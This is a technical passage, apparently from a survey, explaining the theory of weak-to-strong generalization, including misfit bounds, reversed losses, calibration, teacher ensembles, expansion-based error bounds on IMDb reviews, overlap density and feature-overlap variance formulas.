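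They used language models to test their new prediction that the reversed loss should produce better students. GPT-2 models taught larger GPT-2 models on two reward-modelling tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness. Reversed KL gave a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 settings. With reversed losses, the student was at least as accurate as its teacher in 10 of the 12. The theorem does not rule out the two exceptions, because it limits loss, not accuracy. Yao and colleagues warn that the reversed loss may amplify severe noise in the labels.

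Results on larger models were less uniform. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues compared ordinary and reversed cross-entropy on the same two kinds of data, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. The reversed loss did better in all six pairings on helpfulness but worse in five of six on harmlessness. They also tried a loss that switches to the reversed penalty only where the teacher is least sure, and another that adds the two penalties. One of these two was best or tied for best in every pairing, beating ordinary cross-entropy by 0.05 to 3.2 percentage points.

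For yes-or-no tasks, Xu and colleagues proved that moving every label towards 0.5 by the same factor does not change which student is best under reversed cross-entropy. In their tests, accuracy stayed high under the reversed loss even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5, but fell quickly under ordinary cross-entropy. They also offer an explanation for the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues. Their bound for cross-entropy guarantees a larger gain when the student's predictions are less spread out over the possible answers, if the other terms stay the same.

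### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bounded how far a student's calibration can move from its teacher's. Let $m$ be the misfit $\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$ and let MCE be the calibration error summed over classes, which lies between 0 and 2. Then

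$$|\text{MCE}(s)-\text{MCE}(w)|\le 2\sqrt{1-e^{-m}}.$$

The closer a student comes to copying its teacher, the closer its calibration must come to the teacher's, whether the teacher is calibrated well or badly. This bound is loose. In a yes-or-no task, MCE is twice the usual calibration error, so a misfit of only 0.01 still allows the usual error to change by 0.10. That is larger than the errors of the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models in the experiments, which were 0.042 and 0.049.

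Yao and colleagues then trained students for more passes through the weak labels, with those smallest models as teachers. The students became better calibrated but less accurate, as one would expect if they were increasingly copying well-calibrated but weaker teachers. Copying alone cannot explain why the largest GPT-2 student dropped below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. The theory allows this because a companion bound limits the difference between the student's and teacher's errors without determining which is larger.

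### The average teacher

The theorems above take one teacher as given. Xu and colleagues treat the teacher as the result of a random process, since a different training sample or random seed would have produced a different one. Several of these possible teachers could have led to the same student. For a given student, the "posterior distribution of the teacher" is the probability distribution over the teachers that might have produced it. The posterior mean teacher $\bar w$ answers each input with the average of those teachers' answers. (For the KL inequality above, the average is over log-odds instead of probabilities.)

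The argument for squared error uses the bias-variance decomposition. The average squared distance from a set of points to any fixed point equals the squared distance from their mean plus their spread around that mean. Fix a student $s$, average over the teachers that could have produced it, and apply this to the truth and to the student in turn:

$$\mathbb{E}\,d(w,f)=d(\bar w,f)+\text{spread},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,d(w,s)=d(\bar w,s)+\text{spread}.$$

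If the student equals $\bar w$, the right-hand equation implies that the average misfit equals the spread. The left-hand equation then implies that the student's error is lower than the teachers' average error by exactly this misfit. The argument needs neither convexity nor realizability. If the student is only close to $\bar w$, the bound on its error has an extra term that depends on its distance from $\bar w$.

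Xu and colleagues replace those two assumptions with the demanding condition that the student be near an average that usually can't be computed. Their guarantee also holds only on average over training runs, so a particular student may still do worse than its teacher. If a student retains enough detail to identify its teacher, only one teacher is possible, so $\bar w$ is that teacher and a student that matches it gains nothing.

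They show that the condition can hold in a simple linear model even when there are fewer weak labels than teacher parameters, too few to identify the teacher. As the student grows, its gain approaches $B(1-r)$, where $B$ measures how much teachers vary and $r$ is the number of labels divided by the number of parameters. With half as many labels as parameters, the student removes half of the variation. This setting favors the student, because the signal that the teachers share becomes negligible next to their random variation. A model that always output zero would remove all of that variation. The misfit here also shrinks as the student grows, whereas it rose in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's GPT-2 experiments.

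A small example shows what averaging can and cannot do. Three teachers are equally likely to have produced a student, and the student gives the average of their answers. The true answer is 10.

| Teachers' answers | Student's answer | Teachers' average squared error | Misfit | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 8, 11 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 17, 11, 14 | 14 | 22 | 6 | 16 |

In the top row the teachers' errors are +4, −2 and +1, which partly cancel when averaged. In the bottom row every teacher's answer is 3 higher. The misfit and the gain are still 6, but averaging doesn't remove the shared error, so the student does much worse than the teacher that answered 11, whose squared error is 1. The teachers disagree by the same amounts in both rows, so their disagreement can't be used to detect the shared error.

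Xu and colleagues tested the idea on language models by finetuning several copies of one small model on separate portions of data and averaging their predictions. Larger models trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than models trained on one teacher's labels. These students were GPT-2 models and Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Most of the improvement came from lower variance, the part of the error that changes between training runs. The bias, which stays the same, was much larger. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, earlier experiments had already shown that ensembles of weak teachers help, so the theory explains a known finding here.

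### Ensembles of weak teachers

In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained up to five weak teachers one after another. Each new teacher trained mostly on the parts of answers that the previous one had got wrong, so the teachers were less likely to share mistakes. To label a new question, the teachers combined their probabilities for each next word or word fragment, giving more weight to the more accurate teachers. The teachers were Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, and the student had 7 billion. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

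| Dataset | Single teacher | Its student | Ensemble | Its student | Student with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 81.3 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

The student trained on the ensemble's labels was two to three points more accurate than the student trained on the single teacher's, but it gained less over its own teacher on all three datasets. This fits Xu and colleagues' account. If a student improves by cancelling errors that vary between teachers, it has fewer errors to cancel when an ensemble has already removed some of them.

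The students in this experiment also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data that the teachers had used, so the weak labels account for only part of their performance. A student trained on that half alone scored 56.0, 83.5 and 62.9. Compared with that baseline, a single teacher's labels added at most 1.5 points and nothing in mathematics, while the ensemble's labels added between 2.1 and 4.6. Agrawal and colleagues report that an earlier ensemble study by Sang and others found only limited gains.

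Averaging also combines specialised teachers poorly, because it dilutes the contribution of the one that specialises in the subject at hand. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) instead try to identify the most suitable of several such teachers.

### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

Giving the more accurate teachers more weight seems sensible, but *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that it can be the wrong rule. The result concerns squared error and students that are linear models on fixed features. Split each teacher's error into a part the student can reproduce and a part it filters out, and call the reproducible part $a_j$ for teacher $j$. If the student trains on a mixture of the teachers' labels, with weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to one, then

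$$\text{student's error}=A+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j\lambda_j a_j\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $A$ is the error the student would have after training on true labels. The errors that the student filters out do not appear in the formula, however large they are.

In the plane used earlier, the student is confined to the horizontal axis and the truth is at (1, 0). If one teacher is at (1.1, 0.8) and another is at (0.6, 0.1), their squared errors are 0.65 and 0.17, but their students' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the less accurate teacher has the better student. The mixture of the teachers' labels with the lowest error gives the less accurate teacher a weight of 18%, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.097. If that teacher's weight is 80% instead, the errors the student would inherit from the two teachers cancel, and its error is zero.

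Unlabelled data do not reveal the inherited errors, so finding the best weights requires some true labels, but possibly only a few. For these linear students, training on mixed labels gives the same result as training one student per teacher and mixing the students. With $m$ teachers, only $m-1$ weights need to be chosen, however many features the student has. With $n$ true labels, the expected excess error over the best weights is at most $(m-1)v/n$, where $v$ is an upper bound on the average squared label at any input. For five teachers and $v=1$, 400 labels reduce this bound to 0.01. Without further knowledge of how the teachers were trained, the procedure is a form of stacking, a method of combining models that statisticians have used since the 1990s. The new results show which quantities to estimate and how many labels that takes.

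A teacher's accuracy may be a poor guide to its value in real ensembles, but so far the evidence comes from simulations. In one simulated ensemble, the rank correlation between the teachers' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when their errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure. "Accuracy Is Not Value" reports no experiments on language models and leaves open how often the two rankings differ in practice.

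## Expansion and the cost of copying mistakes

The misfit theorems relate a student's gain to the part of the teacher's output that the student fails to reproduce. They do not explain why that part should consist of mistakes, and they assume the teacher labels every example. Lang and colleagues addressed both gaps for classification tasks with a theory based on which examples resemble each other. An OpenAI grant partly funded their work.

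They separate two effects. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student correctly labels examples that the teacher mislabelled. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on examples that the teacher left unlabelled, for instance because its confidence was low.

### A teacher that knows two words

The main example is a crude rule for judging film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. On IMDb, a standard set of film reviews, the rule labels about 6% of the texts.

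Lang and colleagues trained two linear classifiers as students on those labels. The bag-of-words student uses only the number of times each word occurs. The other student uses features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that gives similar features to texts with similar meanings. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reviews (share of test set) | Teacher | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
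|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, truly negative (4%) | 89.5 | 89.5 | 95.5 |
| Labelled, truly positive (2%) | 67.1 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Unlabelled, truly negative (46%) | no label | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Unlabelled, truly positive (48%) | no label | 0.0 | 74.9 |
| All | | 50.1 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student can fit the labels perfectly by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It then reproduces the teacher's rule, including its mistakes, and gives all unlabelled reviews the same answer. This happens because the student can represent the teacher's rule as easily as a much better one. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on true labels.

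The SentenceBERT student has no feature that simply records whether "incredible" occurs. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "an incredible burden", which the rule labels positive. If the student copied that mistake, it would also tend to label similar complaints positive, and training would penalise it for each one that the rule had correctly labelled negative.

### Why older bounds missed the effect

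Researchers had studied training on hand-written rules for years, but their error bounds allowed for neither effect. Lang and colleagues worked out what a 2020 bound by Fu and colleagues implies for the two-word rule. Let $\alpha$ be the rule's error rate on labelled reviews. The bound compares the true answer with the probabilities one would assign after seeing only the label. The difference, summed over the two possible answers, is $2\alpha$ for a correctly labelled review and $2(1-\alpha)$ for a wrongly labelled one. Averaged over both kinds, it is

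$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 2\alpha+\alpha\cdot 2(1-\alpha)=4\alpha(1-\alpha).$$

If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, the student's error on labelled reviews may therefore be as high as 36%. The bound also counts every unlabelled review as an error, so with 6% of reviews labelled, it allows a total error of 96%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Refining the arithmetic would not fix this, because a bound that ignores the student's features must also hold for the bag-of-words student, whose error on labelled reviews equals the teacher's. A useful bound has to depend on what is hard for the student to express.

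An earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues, on models trained on their own predictions, does allow for correction, but applying it to this problem requires the teacher to label at least two thirds of the examples.

### Neighbourhoods, robustness and expansion

The new bounds use three definitions. A *neighbourhood* $N(x)$ is a set of examples that count as close to $x$, such as the fluent paraphrases of a review. The relation must be symmetric, so if $x'$ is a neighbour of $x$, then $x$ is a neighbour of $x'$.

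A student is *$\eta$-robust* at $x$ if it gives a different answer on at most a fraction $\eta$ of $x$'s neighbours, weighted by how likely each is. With $\eta=0$, a single neighbour with a different answer is enough to fail. *Average-case robustness* requires only that the student rarely changes its answer between a random example and a random neighbour of that example. If the answer changes with probability $\gamma$, the student is $\eta$-robust at all but at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of examples.

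Expansion describes how well two sets of examples are connected. Take the examples of one class, such as the truly negative reviews, and let $G$ be those the teacher labelled correctly and $B$ those it labelled wrongly. The data satisfy *$(c,q)$-expansion* from $G$ to $B$ if every subset $U$ of $G$ that contains more than a fraction $q$ of $G$ has

$$P(N(U)\mid B)>c\,P(U\mid G).$$

With $c=0.85$, for example, any 80% of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least 68% of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorems need this only for sets of examples that some possible student gets right and is robust on, which is how the student's features affect the bound.

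Lang and colleagues prove that $c$ equals 1 when the teacher and student use separate parts of each example and those parts are independent given the true answer. Randomly flipped labels are an extreme case, because the flips don't depend on the text. The theory explains why the student models that Burns and colleagues trained far surpassed randomly corrupted labels but barely improved on a teacher whose inputs were a subset of their own.

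### The bound for labelled examples

Consider a yes-or-no task and a student that is robust everywhere. Within one class, let $g$ be the share of $G$ that the student gets right and $u$ the share of $B$ that it gets right. The student disagrees with the weak labels when it is wrong on $G$ or right on $B$, so its misfit, measured here as a rate of disagreement, is

$$m=(1-\alpha)(1-g)+\alpha u.$$

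Its true error is $e=(1-\alpha)(1-g)+\alpha(1-u)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$e=m+\alpha(1-2u).$$

Expansion puts a floor under $u$. The examples in $G$ that the student gets right have neighbours in $B$, and a robust student gives those neighbours the same answer. Since all of them belong to the same class, that answer is correct, so $u\ge cg$. If the student is right on at least three quarters of $G$, then $u\ge\frac34c$ and

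$$e\le m+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

This is the main bound for a fully robust student. If a share $\rho$ of the examples is not robust, the theorem adds $\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\rho$.

The proof argues from correct answers to the teacher's mistakes. Wei and colleagues had argued in the other direction, from the student's errors on wrongly labelled examples to further errors on correctly labelled ones. Their argument is closer to the intuition about the incredible burden, but their theorem requires $c$ in that direction to exceed $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. For the positive film reviews, this threshold is 0.49 and the measured value was 0.32, so the theorem does not apply.

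For the negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured $\alpha=0.11$, $m=0.12$ and $c=0.848$. The bound is then

$$0.12+0.11\,(1-1.272)=0.09,$$

which is below the teacher's error of 0.11. A tighter version, which uses the relation between $u$ and $g$ directly instead of assuming three quarters, gives 0.05. The student's actual error was 0.04.

These formulas give a gain, $\alpha-e$, of $2\alpha u-m$, so disagreeing with the teacher helps only if more than half of the disagreements are corrections. The gain equals the whole misfit only if every disagreement is a correction. When expansion holds, a robust student cannot copy the teacher exactly. With the numbers above, it must disagree with at least $\alpha c$, or about 9%, of the labels.

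### The bound for unlabelled examples

Here the argument does run from errors to penalties. Let $t$ be the student's error on the unlabelled examples of a class, and suppose that these expand to both $G$ and $B$ at rate $c$. The student's errors have neighbours in at least a fraction $ct$ of $G$, where it repeats the error and contradicts a correct label. Its correct answers have neighbours in at least a fraction $c(1-t)$ of $B$, where it contradicts a wrong label. Adding up these disagreements gives

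$$m\ge(1-\alpha)ct+\alpha c(1-t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\le\frac{m-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}.$$

If the right-hand side is smaller than $q$, $q$ replaces it, because sets that small need not expand. The full theorem also adds slightly more than $\rho$ for non-robust examples. The student never trains on the unlabelled reviews, but an error on one of them is likely to show up as a disagreement on a review it does train on.

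### Checking expansion on real reviews

Two random samples of reviews will almost never contain paraphrases of each other, so Lang and colleagues generated the neighbours. For a negative review wrongly labelled positive because it contained "incredible", a paraphrasing model first produced a version with neither "incredible" nor "horrible". GPT-4 then rewrote that version to include "horrible", which gave it the correct label. They used a classifier trained on true labels to filter out rewrites that changed the sentiment.

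For one student, the estimate of $c$ is the share of wrongly labelled reviews whose rewrites the student gets right, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews that it gets right. The theorem requires the lowest such ratio over all possible students, which is too hard to compute, so Lang and colleagues trained five students on different 80% samples of the data and took the lowest ratio. This may overestimate $c$, since another student might have a lower ratio, although using only one rewrite per review pushes the estimate down.

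| Reviews | Teacher's error | Measured $c$ | Misfit | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Labelled, positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Unlabelled, negative | | 0.16 to $G$, 0.98 to $B$ | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Unlabelled, positive | | 0.75 to $G$, 0.55 to $B$ | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The misfits and student errors are the worst of the five runs. All four bounds hold, and the two for unlabelled reviews are well below 0.5, the error of random guessing. Lang and colleagues conclude that the theory can be used to distinguish the class where correction occurs from the class where it does not. That conclusion is too strong for the positive reviews, because a bound above the teacher's error doesn't rule out a gain. On average over the five runs, the student was 2 points more accurate than the teacher, with a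 standard deviation of 4.6.

They also prove that expansion measured on a sample cannot be much higher than the true expansion if the sample is large compared with the student's complexity. That guarantee does not apply here, because the student has 768 features and the test set contains only about a hundred wrongly labelled negative reviews. The check also needs true labels to separate $G$ from $B$ and to filter the rewrites, so nobody could run it on a task that people cannot judge.

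### Who chooses the neighbourhoods?

The theorems hold for any choice of neighbourhoods, but some choices make them unhelpful. If each example's only neighbour is itself, every student is perfectly robust, but nothing expands from $G$ to $B$. If all examples of a class are neighbours, expansion is perfect, but a fully robust student must give the whole class one answer, which nearly assumes the conclusion. For sentiment classification, treating paraphrases as neighbours is a sensible middle choice. For long proofs or large programs, it is much less clear which examples a good student should treat alike.

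### Are strong students robust?

Lang and colleagues left the term for non-robust examples out of the bounds in the table, so its figures assume a perfectly robust student. For the labelled negative reviews, if $c$ stays at 0.85, the tighter bound rises to the teacher's error once about 26% of the reviews are non-robust. With $\eta=0.1$, average-case robustness keeps the share below 26% if the student changes its answer on fewer than 2.6% of random paraphrases. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the average-case theorem requires a stronger form of expansion that ignores the least likely connections between examples, and the experiment measured only the ordinary form.

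One later application did include a robustness term. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applied the theory to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. The model's output had fewer errors than the labels it learned from, and its error was 0.17, below a bound of 0.32.

Neither test used a fully finetuned large language model, and a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. A model that can recognise its teacher's habits can learn to change its answer whenever their cues appear, as the bag-of-words student does with "incredible". In the test where Burns and colleagues wrote the teacher's answer into the question, a student that copies that answer will change its own when someone edits those few words, so the bound gives no guarantee in that case.

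### Mistakes that form clusters

Suppose the teacher labels every sarcastic complaint positive. Most paraphrases of a sarcastic complaint are also sarcastic, so the teacher gives these neighbours the same wrong label. If all of the teacher's mistakes are of this kind, $c$ is zero and the bound becomes $e\le m+\alpha$, which holds for any student, including one that copies the teacher exactly.

Mixed cases give partial gains. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of a class, with half of the mistakes scattered among correctly labelled reviews and half in the sarcastic cluster, then $c$ is at most 0.5. A student that corrects the scattered half and copies the cluster has an error of 5%. Robustness hurts the student inside the cluster because it spreads the wrong answer from one sarcastic review to the next.

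One could connect the cluster to the rest of the data by counting a plainly worded version of each sarcastic review as its neighbour. The guarantee would then require the student to treat the two versions alike, which means it must already understand the sarcasm. Systematic human errors, such as a bias that affects every question on some subject, may well form clusters of this kind.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different framework. It proves that training on biased weak labels does not in general converge to the truth as data accumulate. *Trust Functions* (2026) responds to this problem by trying to identify which weak labels to trust instead of treating them all equally.

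### Overlap density

If gains depend on connections between examples the teacher gets right and examples it gets wrong, training on data with many such connections should help. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) turned this idea into a method for selecting data in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*.

Shin and colleagues assume that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. In a film review, an obvious word of praise might be the easy pattern and a subtle tone of approval the hard one. If a review has both, the teacher labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from that label what the tone means. The student can then judge reviews that have only the tone. The *overlap density* is the share of examples that contain both patterns. Shin and colleagues adapt the correction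 theorem to this setting by assuming expansion from correctly labelled overlap examples to wrongly labelled examples with only the hard pattern.

The patterns can't be observed directly, so a two-step method estimates them without true labels. First, examples on which the teacher has low confidence count as hard-only. Then, among the rest, those whose features are most similar to some hard-only example count as overlap, and the others count as easy-only. By this estimate, overlap made up about 77% of a dataset of Amazon reviews but only 13% of PAWS, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

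The theory predicts that students improve as the share of overlap examples rises, which Burns and colleagues had not measured. Shin and colleagues tested this on 19 language datasets, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters as the teacher and a linear classifier on the features of Llama 3 8B as the student. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had already found consistent gains with this pair of models. Shin and colleagues varied the share of overlap from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of training examples fixed. Accuracy generally rose with overlap, in some cases from below the teacher's level to near that of a student trained on true labels. They saw similar results on many of nine further datasets labeled by hand-written rules.

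A simpler explanation for part of this is that adding overlap also removes the least reliable labels, because the examples without overlap include all those on which the teacher was least confident. In a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, about 90% of the examples classed as non-overlap were hard-only. The language experiments do not separate the two explanations, but a simulation with known patterns supports the overlap account, since adding easy-only examples, which had reliable labels, did not improve the student on hard-only examples.

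Shin and colleagues also tested a procedure for choosing between sources of data. It samples each source, estimates the overlap density and draws more often from the source with the highest estimate, while occasionally trying the others. In a simulation with five sources, it drew increasingly from the one with 80% overlap. For the language datasets, they split each training set into one source with 90% detected overlap and another with 10%. Over 25 rounds, the procedure produced better students than random sampling on some datasets, including Amazon reviews and a set of questions about dialogues. They caution that the procedure will not help where overlap examples are rare or hard to detect. The language test also favoured the method, because they constructed the sources with the same detector that the procedure used to choose between them.

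The theory describes a trained student but not how training produces it. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse the training of small image networks on data containing signals of varying difficulty. For the case where data are plentiful, they prove that the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, and they observe that further training can undo the improvement. This could explain the early peak in accuracy that Burns and colleagues found in language models.

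## Feature overlap between teacher and student

In the OpenAI experiments, students beat their teachers even on easy tasks that the teachers handled well. Dong and colleagues therefore asked why a student surpasses a teacher that is already capable of the task. They argue that the teacher picks up noise from its limited training data, and that a student with different features fails to copy most of it. Lang and colleagues instead attribute the student's gain to robustness that the teacher lacks, and other theories assume that the teacher's features cannot express the truth.

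### Bias, variance and two kinds of dimension

In their model, the teacher is a linear model on fixed features, fitted to $n$ true answers with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to each. The teacher then labels $N$ new examples, and the student is a linear model on its own features, fitted to those labels. The *variance* of either model is the average squared change in its predictions caused by the noise in the original $n$ answers. Its *bias* is the squared error that would remain after averaging its predictions over many draws of that noise.

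The *intrinsic dimension* of a model's features is the number of independent directions in which they vary from input to input. If a network computes 2,048 features but all of them are linear combinations of the same 100 numbers, the intrinsic dimension is 100, and a linear model trained on those features effectively has only 100 weights to fit. We write $d_w$ for the teacher's intrinsic dimension and $d_s$ for the student's.

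The *correlation dimension* $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures how far the two feature spaces overlap. If the models share some directions exactly and all their other directions are at right angles, it is the number of shared directions. In general it is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so a pair of directions 60 degrees apart counts as a quarter. With $V_s$ and $V_w$ as matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each space,

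$$d_{s\wedge w}=\|V_s^\top V_w\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $V_s^\top V_w$. It lies between zero and the smaller of $d_s$ and $d_w$.

Dong and colleagues also assume that a linear function of either model's features can closely approximate the truth. A model's approximation error is the lowest squared error that any such function can reach, and they assume that the sum of the two models' approximation errors is much smaller than $\sigma^2$. Most of the error then comes from variance.

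### The variance formula

Let $v=\sigma^2/(n-d_w-1)$. For features with a Gaussian distribution, the two variances are

$$\text{teacher: }v\,d_w,\qquad \text{student: }v\,d_{s\wedge w}+v\,(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})\,\frac{d_s}{N}.$$

The teacher's noise spreads evenly over its $d_w$ directions and adds $v$ to the variance in each. In the $d_{s\wedge w}$ directions the student shares, it can express the noise and copies it in full. In the remaining $d_w-d_{s\wedge w}$ directions, the noise is unrelated to anything the student can express, so it acts like independent random error in the weak labels. Fitting $d_s$ weights to $N$ labels leaves only a fraction $d_s/N$ of that error.

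Suppose that $d_w=100$, $d_s=20$, the overlap is 10, $n=1{,}000$ and $N=10{,}000$. If one rounds the denominator of $v$ to $n$ and leaves out $\sigma^2$, the teacher's variance is $100/1{,}000=0.1$. The student's is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000}+\frac{20}{10{,}000}\cdot\frac{90}{1{,}000}=0.01+0.00018\approx 0.0102,$$

about a tenth of the teacher's. If all 20 of the student's directions lie within the teacher's, the overlap is 20 and the student's variance doubles to about 0.0202. More weak labels would barely help in either case, because nearly all of the remaining noise is in the shared directions. With an overlap of 10, unlimited weak labels would lower the figure only from 0.0102 to 0.01.

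Dong and colleagues illustrate this with recognising a car's make from a photo. The student might rely on the logo, which is simple, and the teacher on the car's design, which is complex. After training on a few noisy examples, the teacher may associate some curve of the bodywork with the wrong make. Its mistakes then depend on details of the bodywork that are almost unrelated to the logo. For a student that relies on the logo, these mistakes act like random errors and average out over many cars.

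The formula, like expansion, explains the two synthetic tests by Burns and colleagues. A student that has all of its teacher's inputs can express every direction its teacher can, so $d_{s\wedge w}=d_w$ and the formula predicts no gain. Randomly flipped labels are the opposite extreme, because their errors are unrelated to any feature and average out.

However, the overlap cannot be zero if both models can express the true function, because that function then lies in both feature spaces, so they share at least one direction. With zero overlap, the two models' approximation errors would add up to at least the whole variance of the true function in Dong and colleagues' linear framework, although Dong and colleagues treat this as the most favourable case.

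If the student trained directly on the teacher's 1,000 true labels, its variance would be about 0.02, nearly twice what it gets from weak labels when the overlap is 10. Weak labels do better here because the truth lies in the 10 shared directions and they pass on the teacher's noise mainly in those, while direct training fits noisy answers in all 20 of the student's directions. When the overlap is 20, weak labels lose this advantage, and training directly on the true labels would work slightly better.

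### Testing the premises

Real features do not have a clear-cut intrinsic dimension, since their variation tails off gradually. Dong and colleagues extend their analysis to this case with an upper bound that has the same implications. In their image experiments, capturing 99% of the variation in the features of the student, a CLIP vision model, took 443 of 768 directions, which is not a low dimension. The text experiments give better evidence that the student's dimension is low. When they finetuned Electra, a language model with 110 million parameters, about 700 adjustable numbers were enough to keep 90% of its accuracy. Its teachers needed between 4,000 and 8,500, in line with earlier findings that better pretrained models have lower intrinsic dimensions.

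Applying the formula to full finetuning also requires the *kernel regime*, in which the model behaves almost linearly. Dong and colleagues cite this behaviour in defence of linear models. In this regime, the features are the sensitivities of the output to each parameter at the start of training, and they stay fixed. Burns and colleagues, however, found that finetuning improves a model's features.

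The most important premise is that approximation error is small compared with label noise. In a simulation where the two were about equal, the student could fail to beat its teacher. Some of the OpenAI tasks probably violate the premise. A chess puzzle has one known best move, so its label contains almost no noise, and a weak chess model fails because it cannot find the move. That failure is bias, and Dong and colleagues prove much less about bias. Their general bound allows the student's bias to exceed the teacher's by up to the student's approximation error.

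The premise can also hold when both models fit the true function poorly, because it compares approximation error with the label noise and not with the variance of the true function. In the simulation with little overlap, the label noise had a variance of 0.01, while the stated settings give the true function a variance of only about 0.0003. The teacher's features missed roughly four fifths of that variance. With 1,000 true labels, the formula puts the teacher's variance at 0.0025, eight times the error of a model that always outputs zero. The student does far better than its teacher, but even with unlimited weak labels it would do worse than always outputting zero. The simulation therefore confirms that the student removes noise as calculated, but in a setting where neither model has learned anything useful.

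#### Did the experiments measure overlap?

Dong and colleagues report that, on real data, the performance gap recovered (PGR) tended to be higher when the overlap was a smaller share of $d_w$. But their estimates for images are almost uninformative about the actual overlap. The two models had different numbers of features, so the researchers matched the two spaces with a random matrix before comparing them, which erases any relation between the features.

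The reported numbers support this. In a task of estimating people's ages from photos, the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the smaller number of features is within 0.2% of the reported overlap for all five teachers. For ResNet18, for example, 443 × 194 / 512 is 167.9, and the reported value is 167.6. In a task with coloured digits, four teachers had similar intrinsic dimensions, but the reported overlap was between 6 and 7 for the two with 512 features and below 2 for the two with 2,048. A similar calculation that divides by the larger number of features comes within 8% of all four values. The apparent effect of overlap could therefore be an effect of the networks' width, or of anything else that differed between them.

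The experiments better support the role of noise. Adding noise to the true labels raised PGR in age estimation, digit recognition and sentiment classification. In the age experiments, PGR also fell as the teacher received more true labels, as expected if the student gains by removing the teacher's noise and more labels leave less of it to remove. Burns and colleagues had not run these tests, so the results count as confirmed predictions. The OpenAI tasks don't show the same pattern. PGR was lowest in reward modelling, where labels are noisy because people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, though that task differs from the others in many ways besides noise.

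### What the teacher misses and the student captures

Xue and colleagues, whose work an OpenAI grant partly funded, compare the two models on the same inputs and so avoid the matching problem. They study the student's shortfall, which is the squared difference between its predictions and those it would make after training on true labels. Let $y$ be the list of true answers to the $n$ examples that the teacher labels. Let $P_w$ be the operation that keeps the part of such a list that the teacher can express with its main features, and let $P_s$ do the same for the student. "Main" features are those that vary enough for the training sample to pin them down. With $I$ as the operation that leaves the list unchanged, the theorem gives

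$$\text{shortfall}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\|^2.$$

Here $(I-P_w)\,y$ is the teacher's error, the part of the truth that it misses. Applying $P_s$ keeps the part of that error that the student can express and therefore reproduces. A large value is bad because it means the student would have learned much from true labels that the weak labels left out.

This result is compatible with Dong and colleagues' finding that differences between the models help, since the two concern different errors. The student does better when the teacher's noise lies in directions that the student lacks, but worse when the truth lies in directions that the teacher lacks. Under both results, a good teacher shares with the student the features the task requires and few others.

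Xue and colleagues give an example in which the true answer $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The teacher's main feature mixes $y$ with unrelated noise $\zeta$, also of variance 1, in the form $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$. The teacher's best prediction is then $0.6y+\sqrt{0.24}\,\zeta$, and its squared error is $0.16+0.24=0.4$. The student's main feature is $y$ itself, so it learns $0.6y$ from the teacher's predictions. This removes the noise but still scales the answer down by the same factor as the teacher, leaving an error of 0.16.

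The student in this example also has a vast number of faint random features. These let it fit the weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples while hardly affecting its predictions on new ones. Statisticians call this benign overfitting, and Wu and Sahai had proved that it can occur in weak-to-strong training for one family of data distributions. Benign overfitting complicates the use of misfit as a measure of gain, because the student's misfit is close to zero on the training examples but 0.24 on new inputs, which is exactly the amount by which the student beats its teacher.

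#### Predicting students' errors

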